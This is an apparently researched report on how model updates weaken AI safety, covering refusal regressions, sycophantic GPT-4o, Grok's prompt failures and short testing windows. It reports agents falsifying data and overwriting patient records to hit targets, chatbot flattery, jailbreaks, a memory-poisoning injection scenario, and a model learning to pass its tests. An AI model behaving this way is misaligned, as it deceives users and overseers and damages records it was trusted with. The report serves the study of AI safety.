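Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training for another purpose can weaken those refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* with fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples. They fine-tuned two models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, with a single pass through a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, either Alpaca or Dolly.

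Before and after this training, Qi and colleagues gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose every time:

| Model | Training examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
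| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

When they trained Llama-2 on examples that combined pictures and text, the share went from 0% to 18.8%.

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, and refusing may be one of the skills lost. Training a model to be helpful may also work directly against training it to refuse. Both kinds of training adjust the same weights, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the weights that matter for safety are not separated from the rest.

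With every collection of examples, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other requests. A developer that repeated only its hate speech tests, for example, could have missed most of the problem.

Adding safety examples to the training data partly helped. Mixing 250 of them into Alpaca lowered the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo after training from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000, the share was 22.1%, still about four times the original figure.

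These experiments imitate a customer who adapts a model without taking precautions. A developer preparing an update has far more safety data, can repeat the original safety training, and can test the result before release. The study shows that harmless training can weaken refusals, but not how often commercial updates do so.

### Regressions between commercial versions

A commercial update may change many things at once, and outsiders rarely know which. But they can ask the old and new versions the same questions and compare the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*

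The two models' safety changed in opposite directions between March and June. GPT-4's direct answers to 100 sensitive questions fell from 21 to five, while GPT-3.5's rose from two to eight. When Chen and colleagues added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals, GPT-4 gave 78 direct answers in March and 31 in June.

The same update to GPT-4 made its programming answers more often correct but harder to use. The June version put formatting marks around its code, so the share of answers that customers could run directly fell from 52% to 10%. With the marks removed, 70% of the answers were correct, up from 52%. But if a company's software ran the answers automatically without removing the marks, most of them would have failed.

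The study became famous for a different result, an apparent collapse in GPT-4's ability to recognise prime numbers. The newsletter article *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, from AI as Normal Technology, objected that the first version of the study had tested only primes. The March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "not prime", so the test favoured the March model. The article concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but found no evidence that it had lost capability. Chen and colleagues added non-primes in response, according to a later comment by AI as Normal Technology, and still found a drop in accuracy from 84% to 51%. The newsletter had used non-primes without small factors, which are harder to tell from primes, and this probably explains much of the disagreement.

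The distinction between capability and behaviour is valid but less reassuring for safety, because refusing a request is a behaviour. If an update makes a model more likely to give out information about poisons that it could already provide, the model is more dangerous even though its capabilities are the same.

Li and colleagues provide the most useful recent comparison because they ran nine pairs of older and newer models through the same 40 scenarios. Four other AI models judged the runs (a model's verdict on its own runs didn't count). The table shows the share of runs in which the agent intentionally broke an ethical, legal or safety rule.

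| Family | Versions | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| Minimax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% |
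| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |

Only the increases for Grok and GPT are too large to explain by chance. The average severity of violations clearly fell for GLM, Minimax and Gemini, which is good evidence of improvement. The study is a stress test with invented scenarios and no human check on the judges, and Li and colleagues don't present the percentages as estimates of how often these agents misbehave in real work.

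In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested four models, and later their successors, with 726 hostile prompts, half of which included images. People judged the responses. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to about 4% of the text-only prompts and 7% of those with images, while GPT-5 did so for 26% and 27%. Claude Sonnet's rate rose from under 3% for version 3.5 to nearly 20% for version 4.5. Both newer models also refused outright less often.

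The reported sizes of these changes may be unreliable. Elsewhere the paper puts the overall increase at 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, and reports a small fall for GPT on text-only prompts, which is inconsistent with its rates. The panel of raters also shrank from 17 people to 12 between the two rounds, and a stricter panel would make a newer model look worse. A stricter panel can't fully explain the increases, though, because the rates for Mistral's Pixtral models fell.

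Newer models do better on other tests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models and found that later GPT and Claude models committed steadily fewer violations, while the decline was less consistent for Gemini and Qwen. OpenAI's later models look safer when they control a care robot but less safe when they have a business target. A developer that ran only one of these tests could misjudge the models' safety in the other kind of work.

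Safety can also worsen in one model generation and improve again in a later one. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used a program that evolves a varied set of attacks on Google's Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Each model had only three runs, but Gemma 3 did worst in all of them. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found a similar dip in the security of code written by models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. Comparing only the first and newest versions in each family would have shown an improvement and missed the decline in the versions people used in between.

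Most of these studies compare models several months apart, which differ by much more than a small update. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) comes closer to the ordinary case of a small update. It compared successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, both now old, on requests such as translating a violent text. In each family, one update made the model more prone to this kind of misuse. There is little public evidence about individual updates to the systems now in service.

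### Changes that interact

Two changes can each pass their tests and still cause a fault together. Chen and colleagues found an example in how GPT-4 follows instructions. Between March and June 2023, its accuracy on three formatting instructions changed little when they tested each one alone (−2%, +4% and −1%). But accuracy fell by 24% when they asked it to remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word, and by 9.2% when they asked it to add commas and capitalise letters.

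Modifications to a product can combine in the same way. If a developer lets an assistant read web pages and, separately, lets it keep notes between conversations, a malicious page could plant an instruction in the notes that affects the assistant weeks later. Testing each feature on its own would not have revealed this. OpenAI also gives an interaction between changes as one explanation for the flattering version of GPT-4o (described in "Updates that went wrong in ChatGPT and Grok in 2025").

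Developers can rarely test every combination of changes. If a developer has *m* optional changes that can each be on or off, there are 2^*m* possible systems, but testing each change alone takes only *m* runs. Ten changes give 1,024 possible systems, and 20 give 1,048,576. If each run takes an hour on one machine, testing the 20 changes separately takes 20 hours, while testing every combination takes about 120 years.

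A developer that ships a single configuration to everyone can test only that one, so these numbers overstate the difficulty for a simple product. They matter more when customers can switch features on and off, when different groups of users get different versions, or when a combined test has failed and the team has to work out which changes are responsible. Testing every pair of changes is a sensible compromise. It takes 190 runs for 20 changes, but it can miss a fault that occurs only when three changes are combined.

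Small, frequent updates make it easier to find the cause of a problem. When something breaks, a developer that ships one change at a time knows where to look, unlike one that releases 20 changes together. This advantage depends on testing each new version as a whole, with all the earlier changes in place, so more updates require more tests.

### New instructions, tools and memory

The experiments by Qi and colleagues also show how much a system prompt can matter. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a different system prompt for each set of training examples. Before training it on any of them, they tested it with each prompt on the same 330 harmful instructions. The share of worst-scoring answers was 1.8% with one prompt, 4.5% with another and 5.5% with a third. Oddly, the prompt with the lowest rate was the one that told the model always to carry out users' instructions. A developer can't reliably predict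 the effect of a new prompt by reading it.

Li and colleagues found a much larger difference between two scenarios that required almost the same work. In both, the agent had to check whether experimental results met a statistical threshold and then write a report. When the report was for a journal, agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs, mostly by manipulating the data. When it was to renew a research grant, they broke the rules in 4.5%. The scenarios differed in more than the description of the agent's role, so the wording alone may not explain the gap. Still, a developer that had tested only the grant version would have had little reason to expect so many violations in the journal version.

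Tools affect how much damage a bad decision can do. In another of these scenarios, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the patients in the database qualify. One model, Minimax-M2.7, dismissed the laboratory results of the other 25 as typing errors and overwrote them. With read-only access, it could have recommended this but not done it. If a developer tests a read-only version and later lets it edit files, the earlier tests can't have covered falsifying records.

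New tools also change what people ask for. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a promising way to test an update, where developers give the new model the beginnings of past conversations and examine how it continues them. This resembles real use much more closely than invented questions do. But past conversations contain no requests for a tool that didn't exist yet, so the method is a poor test of updates that give a system new abilities.

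Memory raises a similar problem. A test that starts from a blank conversation can't show how an assistant behaves after it has stored months of notes about one user. Harm caused by stored notes or documents is at least fairly easy to stop, because they don't change the model's weights and the developer can delete them.

### Models that keep learning in use

Deleting a note does not undo what a model has learned through changes to its weights. In continual learning, these changes happen while the model serves users, so testers have no fixed version to examine. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from users' reactions.

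When CodeBot refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and often they are. CodeBot learns that people who object usually have good reasons, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. After six months, the original test of its refusals no longer describes how it behaves, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to weaken it.

Testing such a system constantly would not fully solve the problem, because the system might also learn from the tests and become good at passing them. The initiative would like researchers to find the internal mechanisms that make a model refuse, then check whether they survive each round of learning. Current methods can't do this reliably, since they mostly deal with models that don't change.

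In January 2026 the initiative thought continual learning at scale was some way off for the most advanced models, whose developers still released separate versions. But continual learning is commercially attractive, because customers want an assistant that remembers corrections and keeps up with new software, and a company that offered one would have less need to wait for the next release.

### How many updates could raise risk

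The experiments show that updates can make systems less safe, but they cover too few updates to establish how often this happens. The Future Society examined many more updates, but in less depth, for *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*. It judged that 61.1% of the 143 updates could increase systemic risk and that 4.8% focused on safety and security.

To reach these figures, the researchers read the companies' public changelogs and sorted the updates into eight types. They then compared each type with the sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 143, so the researchers may have counted some entries more than once or left some out.

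The researchers judged each update by its description and didn't test the systems before and after it, so the study doesn't measure harm. The study lists Google's launch of a Gemini app for iPhones among the updates that should lead to a full risk assessment, because it extends the model to a new platform. More people can misuse a model that is easier to reach, but the model itself may not have changed.

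The method can also miss risky updates. A company may describe a round of fine-tuning as a minor performance improvement, and The Future Society suggests that minor improvements could have a simpler assessment or none. But fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals in experiments by Qi and colleagues. Even updates meant to improve safety can have side effects. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites research in which safety training made models better at resisting jailbreaks but less robust at sorting text into categories. A short description of an update is therefore a weak basis for deciding how much to test it. The section "Release methods that limit the harm from each change" discusses this problem.

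The study measured performance gains that matter for tests of dangerous capabilities. On average, updated models were 10.2% more accurate than the initial releases on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning. A model that was too weak at launch to help with a dangerous task may be able to help after gains of that size.

### What automated tests catch and miss

A developer can reasonably argue that most changes are harmless and don't require repeating every test. Correcting an out-of-date product name in a system prompt, for example, is unlikely to make a model more willing to help someone build a weapon. The formula in "How the cost of delay shortens testing" partly supports this argument. With the costs in the first row of its table, a developer would do no slow testing on a change with less than a 4% chance of containing a serious fault. But the developer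 has to estimate that chance before testing, and few people would have guessed that one pass of training on ordinary instructions could weaken a model's refusals so much.

Automated regression tests reduce the need to guess whether earlier results still hold after a change. Once a developer has written the prompts and a program to score the answers, it can run them on every new version at little cost and without delaying the release much. A set like the 330 instructions that Qi and colleagues used would easily detect a rise in harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. Developers have little excuse for not testing for large, general faults like this, even when a rival is about to release something.

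Such tests are much worse at finding faults that an average hides. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. In one of its tests, Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the cases that Llama 3 had got right, although it was better overall. Going back to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of Llama 3.1's correct judgements, so even a rollback can break things for customers who have adapted to the new version.

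If developers could predict which cases an update will break, they could check those first. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, across six updates and six benchmarks. Different signs worked for different tasks, but none worked for all of them.

Tests can also miss rare faults. Replaying a million past conversations, as in the deployment simulations, has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. The replay also needs a reliable way to recognise misbehaviour, and detecting deception often depends on the model's written reasoning revealing its intentions. Many tests, including those of Ford and colleagues, stop after a single question and answer, so they can't detect a model that gives in only after a long argument.

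Rerunning old attacks is an especially unreliable way to test a new model. In the Gemma study, attacks that produced harmful content from one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A developer that tried every successful attack on the old model against the new one could see nearly all of them fail and conclude that it had fixed the problem. Yet Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2 once the program searched for new weaknesses. That search has to start again with each version, and it takes far longer than rerunning old attacks.

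## Updates that went wrong in ChatGPT and Grok in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Ten weeks later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, switched off its chatbot Grok on the social network X after Grok began praising Hitler. Both companies published explanations of how the faulty change had reached users. They had a stake in how the explanations made them look, but journalists have since reported some of what they left out, particularly about OpenAI.

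### How the flattering version of GPT-4o reached users

The update combined many small adjustments that OpenAI had tested separately, meant to help the model make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Engineers made many versions of the model and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

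One of the adjustments added a reward signal, a source of the ratings that guide post-training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

Two changes can together make training favor flattery when neither would alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose training scores each answer partly for quality and partly for approval. An honest answer gets 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.66. Raising approval's weight to 40% leaves the honest answer ahead, by 0.78 to 0.72. A second increase of the same size, to 60%, puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.78 to 0.72.

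OpenAI then gave the remaining versions to small groups of users in A/B tests. Staff called the most successful version HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

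OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not measure sycophancy, so the company had to weigh good scores against its testers' unease. It decided to launch the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model."

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. People soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI had decided by Sunday to withdraw the update and began the rollback on Monday.

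The rollback restored a version from late March, known as GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. But GG was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model until GPT-5 in August.

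OpenAI's choice of GG is stronger evidence of a trade-off between safety and performance than its launch of HH. When it chose GG, OpenAI already knew that ChatGPT was flattering users too much, but it kept a version that still had some of this problem because it was more capable.

### How far commercial pressure explains the failure

The launch went wrong because OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy, relied on a measure that rewarded what users liked, and gave that measure more weight than its testers' warning. Commercial pressure probably contributed to each of these failures to a different degree.

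OpenAI could have had a launch test for sycophancy, since Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. It had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the launch process. The tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, but a flattering chatbot can also hurt users who have no bad intentions.

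In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Two years later, it was measuring whether users came back in much more detail than whether the chatbot told them the truth about their ideas. Haste before one launch doesn't explain such a long-lasting gap well. A better explanation is that OpenAI gave measuring truthfulness a low priority, perhaps partly for commercial reasons. It is a reasonable inference that OpenAI measured usage first because usage brings in money.

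The reliance on user approval has a clearer commercial origin. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, oversaw the April update. By then, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. OpenAI says it tracks this share because people return to a useful product. That is often true, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI had also learned that training on users' preferences worked commercially. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe how OpenAI put ChatGPT's popularity ahead of more ambitious research. They report that GPT-4o owed much of its appeal to training on which of two answers users preferred, but that early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the method for later updates because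 users liked the results, despite warnings from some staff.

There is much less evidence about the decision to launch. Neither OpenAI's account nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries's description of that decision mentions a deadline, a rival or lost revenue. Even managers with no interest in revenue might have trusted a favourable A/B test over a few colleagues' impressions. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) considered trusting the test over those impressions the biggest mistake, and OpenAI agreed that its decision was wrong.

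As with Claude Code's system prompt, more of the same testing would probably not have revealed the problem. A delay would have helped if OpenAI had used it to find out what was bothering its testers, perhaps by writing the missing test. The cost of delay may have discouraged OpenAI from doing so, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

### Why user approval is a misleading signal

OpenAI used people's reactions both to train the model and, through an A/B test, to decide whether to release it. A model trained to please users will tend to do well in a test of whether it pleases them, so the A/B test was a weak check on that part of the training.

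Ratings also come too early, because people judge an answer when they read it, before they have followed the advice. Someone who hears that a bad business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up and lose their savings a year later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help when people eventually regret the advice, but it would help less when a person with delusions stays grateful to the chatbot that confirms them.

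Serious harm may also be too rare for a small trial to detect. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, but did not establish whether ChatGPT had contributed. If an A/B test had 10,000 people in each group, about seven in each would show such signs. Even if the new version doubled that number to 14, the difference could easily be due to chance. In April 2025, OpenAI was also not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

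A developer that measures success by usage can count harm as success. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more. But a developer that rewards more frequent use is rewarding a pattern common among the users who are doing worst.

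The same measure can count against a safer model. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, some users found it cold and felt as if they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

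Even so, user reactions exposed the problem with HH. The people who complained in public may have been unlike the average person in the trial. They could also explain what was wrong, which a user can't do with a click. In a count of preferences, someone who slightly likes a compliment cancels out someone who is alarmed by the flattery. Developers can learn a lot from users before a launch if they read the complaints as well as the totals.

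### What OpenAI has done since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results were good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release. It also said it would announce every update to the models in ChatGPT, however subtle, along with the update's known limitations. It had not announced the April changes in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

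Outsiders can fairly easily check OpenAI's promise to announce updates, but its promise to block launches is harder to check because the public seldom hears about models the company holds back for their personality.

Later models give indirect evidence of progress. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the organisation Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. Researchers at MIT also found a significant improvement in simulated crises. But the Stanford team found that GPT-5 missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI had said GPT-4o's safeguards could "degrade" in such conversations. OpenAI says it has since made the safeguards more reliable.

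OpenAI also relaxed some of its caution. Altman said in October that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and customers could again choose a friendlier personality. In December he declared a "code red" and moved staff from other projects to improve ChatGPT faster, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). These events show how strong commercial pressure had become by the end of 2025, but they can't establish what decided a launch the previous April.

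OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, still used it every day. Some were deeply attached to it and thought that newer models lacked its warmth, partly because of added safeguards.

Several people have sued OpenAI over GPT-4o. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued that August. He had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the HH update, so an account of the harm that covers only the three days before OpenAI withdrew HH would omit his case. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to a summary on the Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, which cites the Associated Press, the lawyers claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that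 it was too sycophantic and manipulative.

Suits over GPT-4o continued in 2026. One plaintiff alleges that it reinforced her former partner's delusions and helped him harass her with false psychological reports, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes another plaintiff, a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.

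These are allegations, and most concern GPT-4o in general, not one update. The November claim matters most for the argument about haste because, if proven, it would link an early release to a known safety problem.

### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

Grok replies to people on X who mention it in a post. Its failures in 2025 came mainly from changes to its instructions.

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed Grok's system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic, according to xAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of these claims. The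 behaviour stopped within a few hours.

xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that whoever made it had got round its review process. It did not name the person or explain how. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor the chatbot's answers day and night. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February. On that occasion, users found that Grok had instructions not to name Musk when they asked who spread misinformation, according to PolitiFact.

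The July failure followed several changes within days. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend, xAI added instructions to the published system prompt for Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that supplies Grok's instructions. The update accidentally added a set of old instructions to the prompt, according to xAI's statement, which the Dutch page *Groks instructies* reproduces.

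The next day, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic messages. It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to a letter from 16 members of Congress (U.S. Senate, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). xAI noticed the problem in the morning but did not disable Grok's replies until 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later. The update had been active for 16 hours.

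xAI tested the old instructions separately and traced the fault to three of them, which told Grok not to fear offending people who were politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI found that these instructions led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread and to set aside its core values in order to engage the user. Grok's behavior came from instructions in its prompt, whereas GPT-4o had learned to please people from users' clicks.

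xAI says it normally tests a new model alone, then tests it again with Grok's prompt and tools. Its statement doesn't say whether the code update of 7 July went through these tests. Afterwards xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the system, replayed the posts that had set Grok off, and added further checks before release. The members of Congress asked whether the May and July changes had followed the usual process and whether any test had given a warning.

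xAI's explanation is probably incomplete. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI withdrew the directive about political incorrectness on 8 July, but xAI did not include that line among the three it blamed. Musk also partly blamed the underlying model, although xAI had said that the cause was independent of it. After working on the system prompt for several hours, he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025).

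Publishing Grok's prompts, as xAI had promised in May, was not enough to prevent the failure in July, when a separate piece of code added instructions. Outsiders can check a prompt only if they see all the text the model receives.

xAI also kept changing the prompt. On 11 July it told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and on 15 July it brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The newspaper had put 41 political questions to Grok with the prompts from different dates. By 11 July, the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them. A version for businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

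Also on 15 July, xAI changed the prompt of its new model, Grok 4, to correct two other faults. When someone asked its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When someone asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said, as Willison reports. Fast updates let xAI correct such faults within days, but also restore a permission it had withdrawn a week earlier.

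Commercial incentives explain less of Grok's failures than of GPT-4o's. xAI said the May failure happened because one person broke the rules. Musk's dissatisfaction with Grok's political answers seems to have driven at least some of the July changes, since he had publicly promised to correct those answers. xAI may have wanted engaging replies for commercial reasons, and the July failure came just before the launch of Grok 4, but xAI did not say in its statement that the launch had hurried anyone.

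### Drawing conclusions from two cases

The failures at OpenAI and xAI show that developers cannot safely skip behavioural tests on small changes. OpenAI expected its update to be subtle, and later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch." xAI's fault came from a few lines of old text.

We can't estimate how often updates go wrong from these few famous failures, because we hear more about bad updates than uneventful ones. People also noticed these failures because the results were public, strange and easy to share. A model that became slightly worse at questioning a user's medical beliefs might attract no attention. Similarly, the milder flattery of ChatGPT's GG version caused less outcry and lasted much longer.

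These cases also cannot show that rushed updates fail more often than others. To find out, researchers would have to compare updates that received different amounts of testing, and developers would have to disclose how long they tested each one. OpenAI disclosed when it released and withdrew HH, but not how many days its testers had used the model before they said it felt wrong.

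## How much time testers get before a release

Developers rarely disclose how long their own staff test a model. Most of what the public knows about testing time comes from insiders who talk to journalists and from outside testers who report how long they had.

### The Financial Times report on OpenAI

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months of testing for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

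The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that, according to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. This account links short testing periods to competition more directly than anything OpenAI has published about the GPT-4o update.

The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had committed to testing its models for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but had run those tests only on older, less capable models. These misuse tests involve fine-tuning a model on purpose-built data and consulting experts. Some tests also used checkpoints that OpenAI went on to develop further. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

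OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard requires tests with fine-tuning.

Eight sources are good evidence that some testers had only days, and OpenAI defended its methods in its reply without disputing that. But people with complaints are more likely to talk to a newspaper, so what these sources described may not be typical.

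The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker than it looks. According to GPT-4's system card, quoted in miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch. The quoted passage doesn't state how long any one expert had the model. The six months may cover the whole project, including the time OpenAI needed to find testers and decide what to test, while the "days" of 2025 refer to how long individual testers had access.

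GPT-4 was also unusual. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023 but seems to have had no special access for some time afterwards, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has a gap between March 2023 and August 2024, so a week with a new model was more access than METR had been getting.

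### How long outside testers have had

The table shows how long outside testers had with some well-known models. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

| Model | Tester | Time with the model | Version tested | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Outside experts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
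| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch, as a group | Several snapshots | Not stated |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | Not stated |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week | Not stated | Not stated |
| o3 (April 2025) | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Earlier checkpoints | Saw only some of OpenAI's own results |
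| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | Checkpoints | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Under a week | Early snapshot | Short notice |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | Checkpoints | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not stated | Not stated |
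| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints | Capped number of queries |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | UK AISI | Not stated | Checkpoints | Anthropic could redact the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint, and a version without safeguards | OpenAI had to approve the report |

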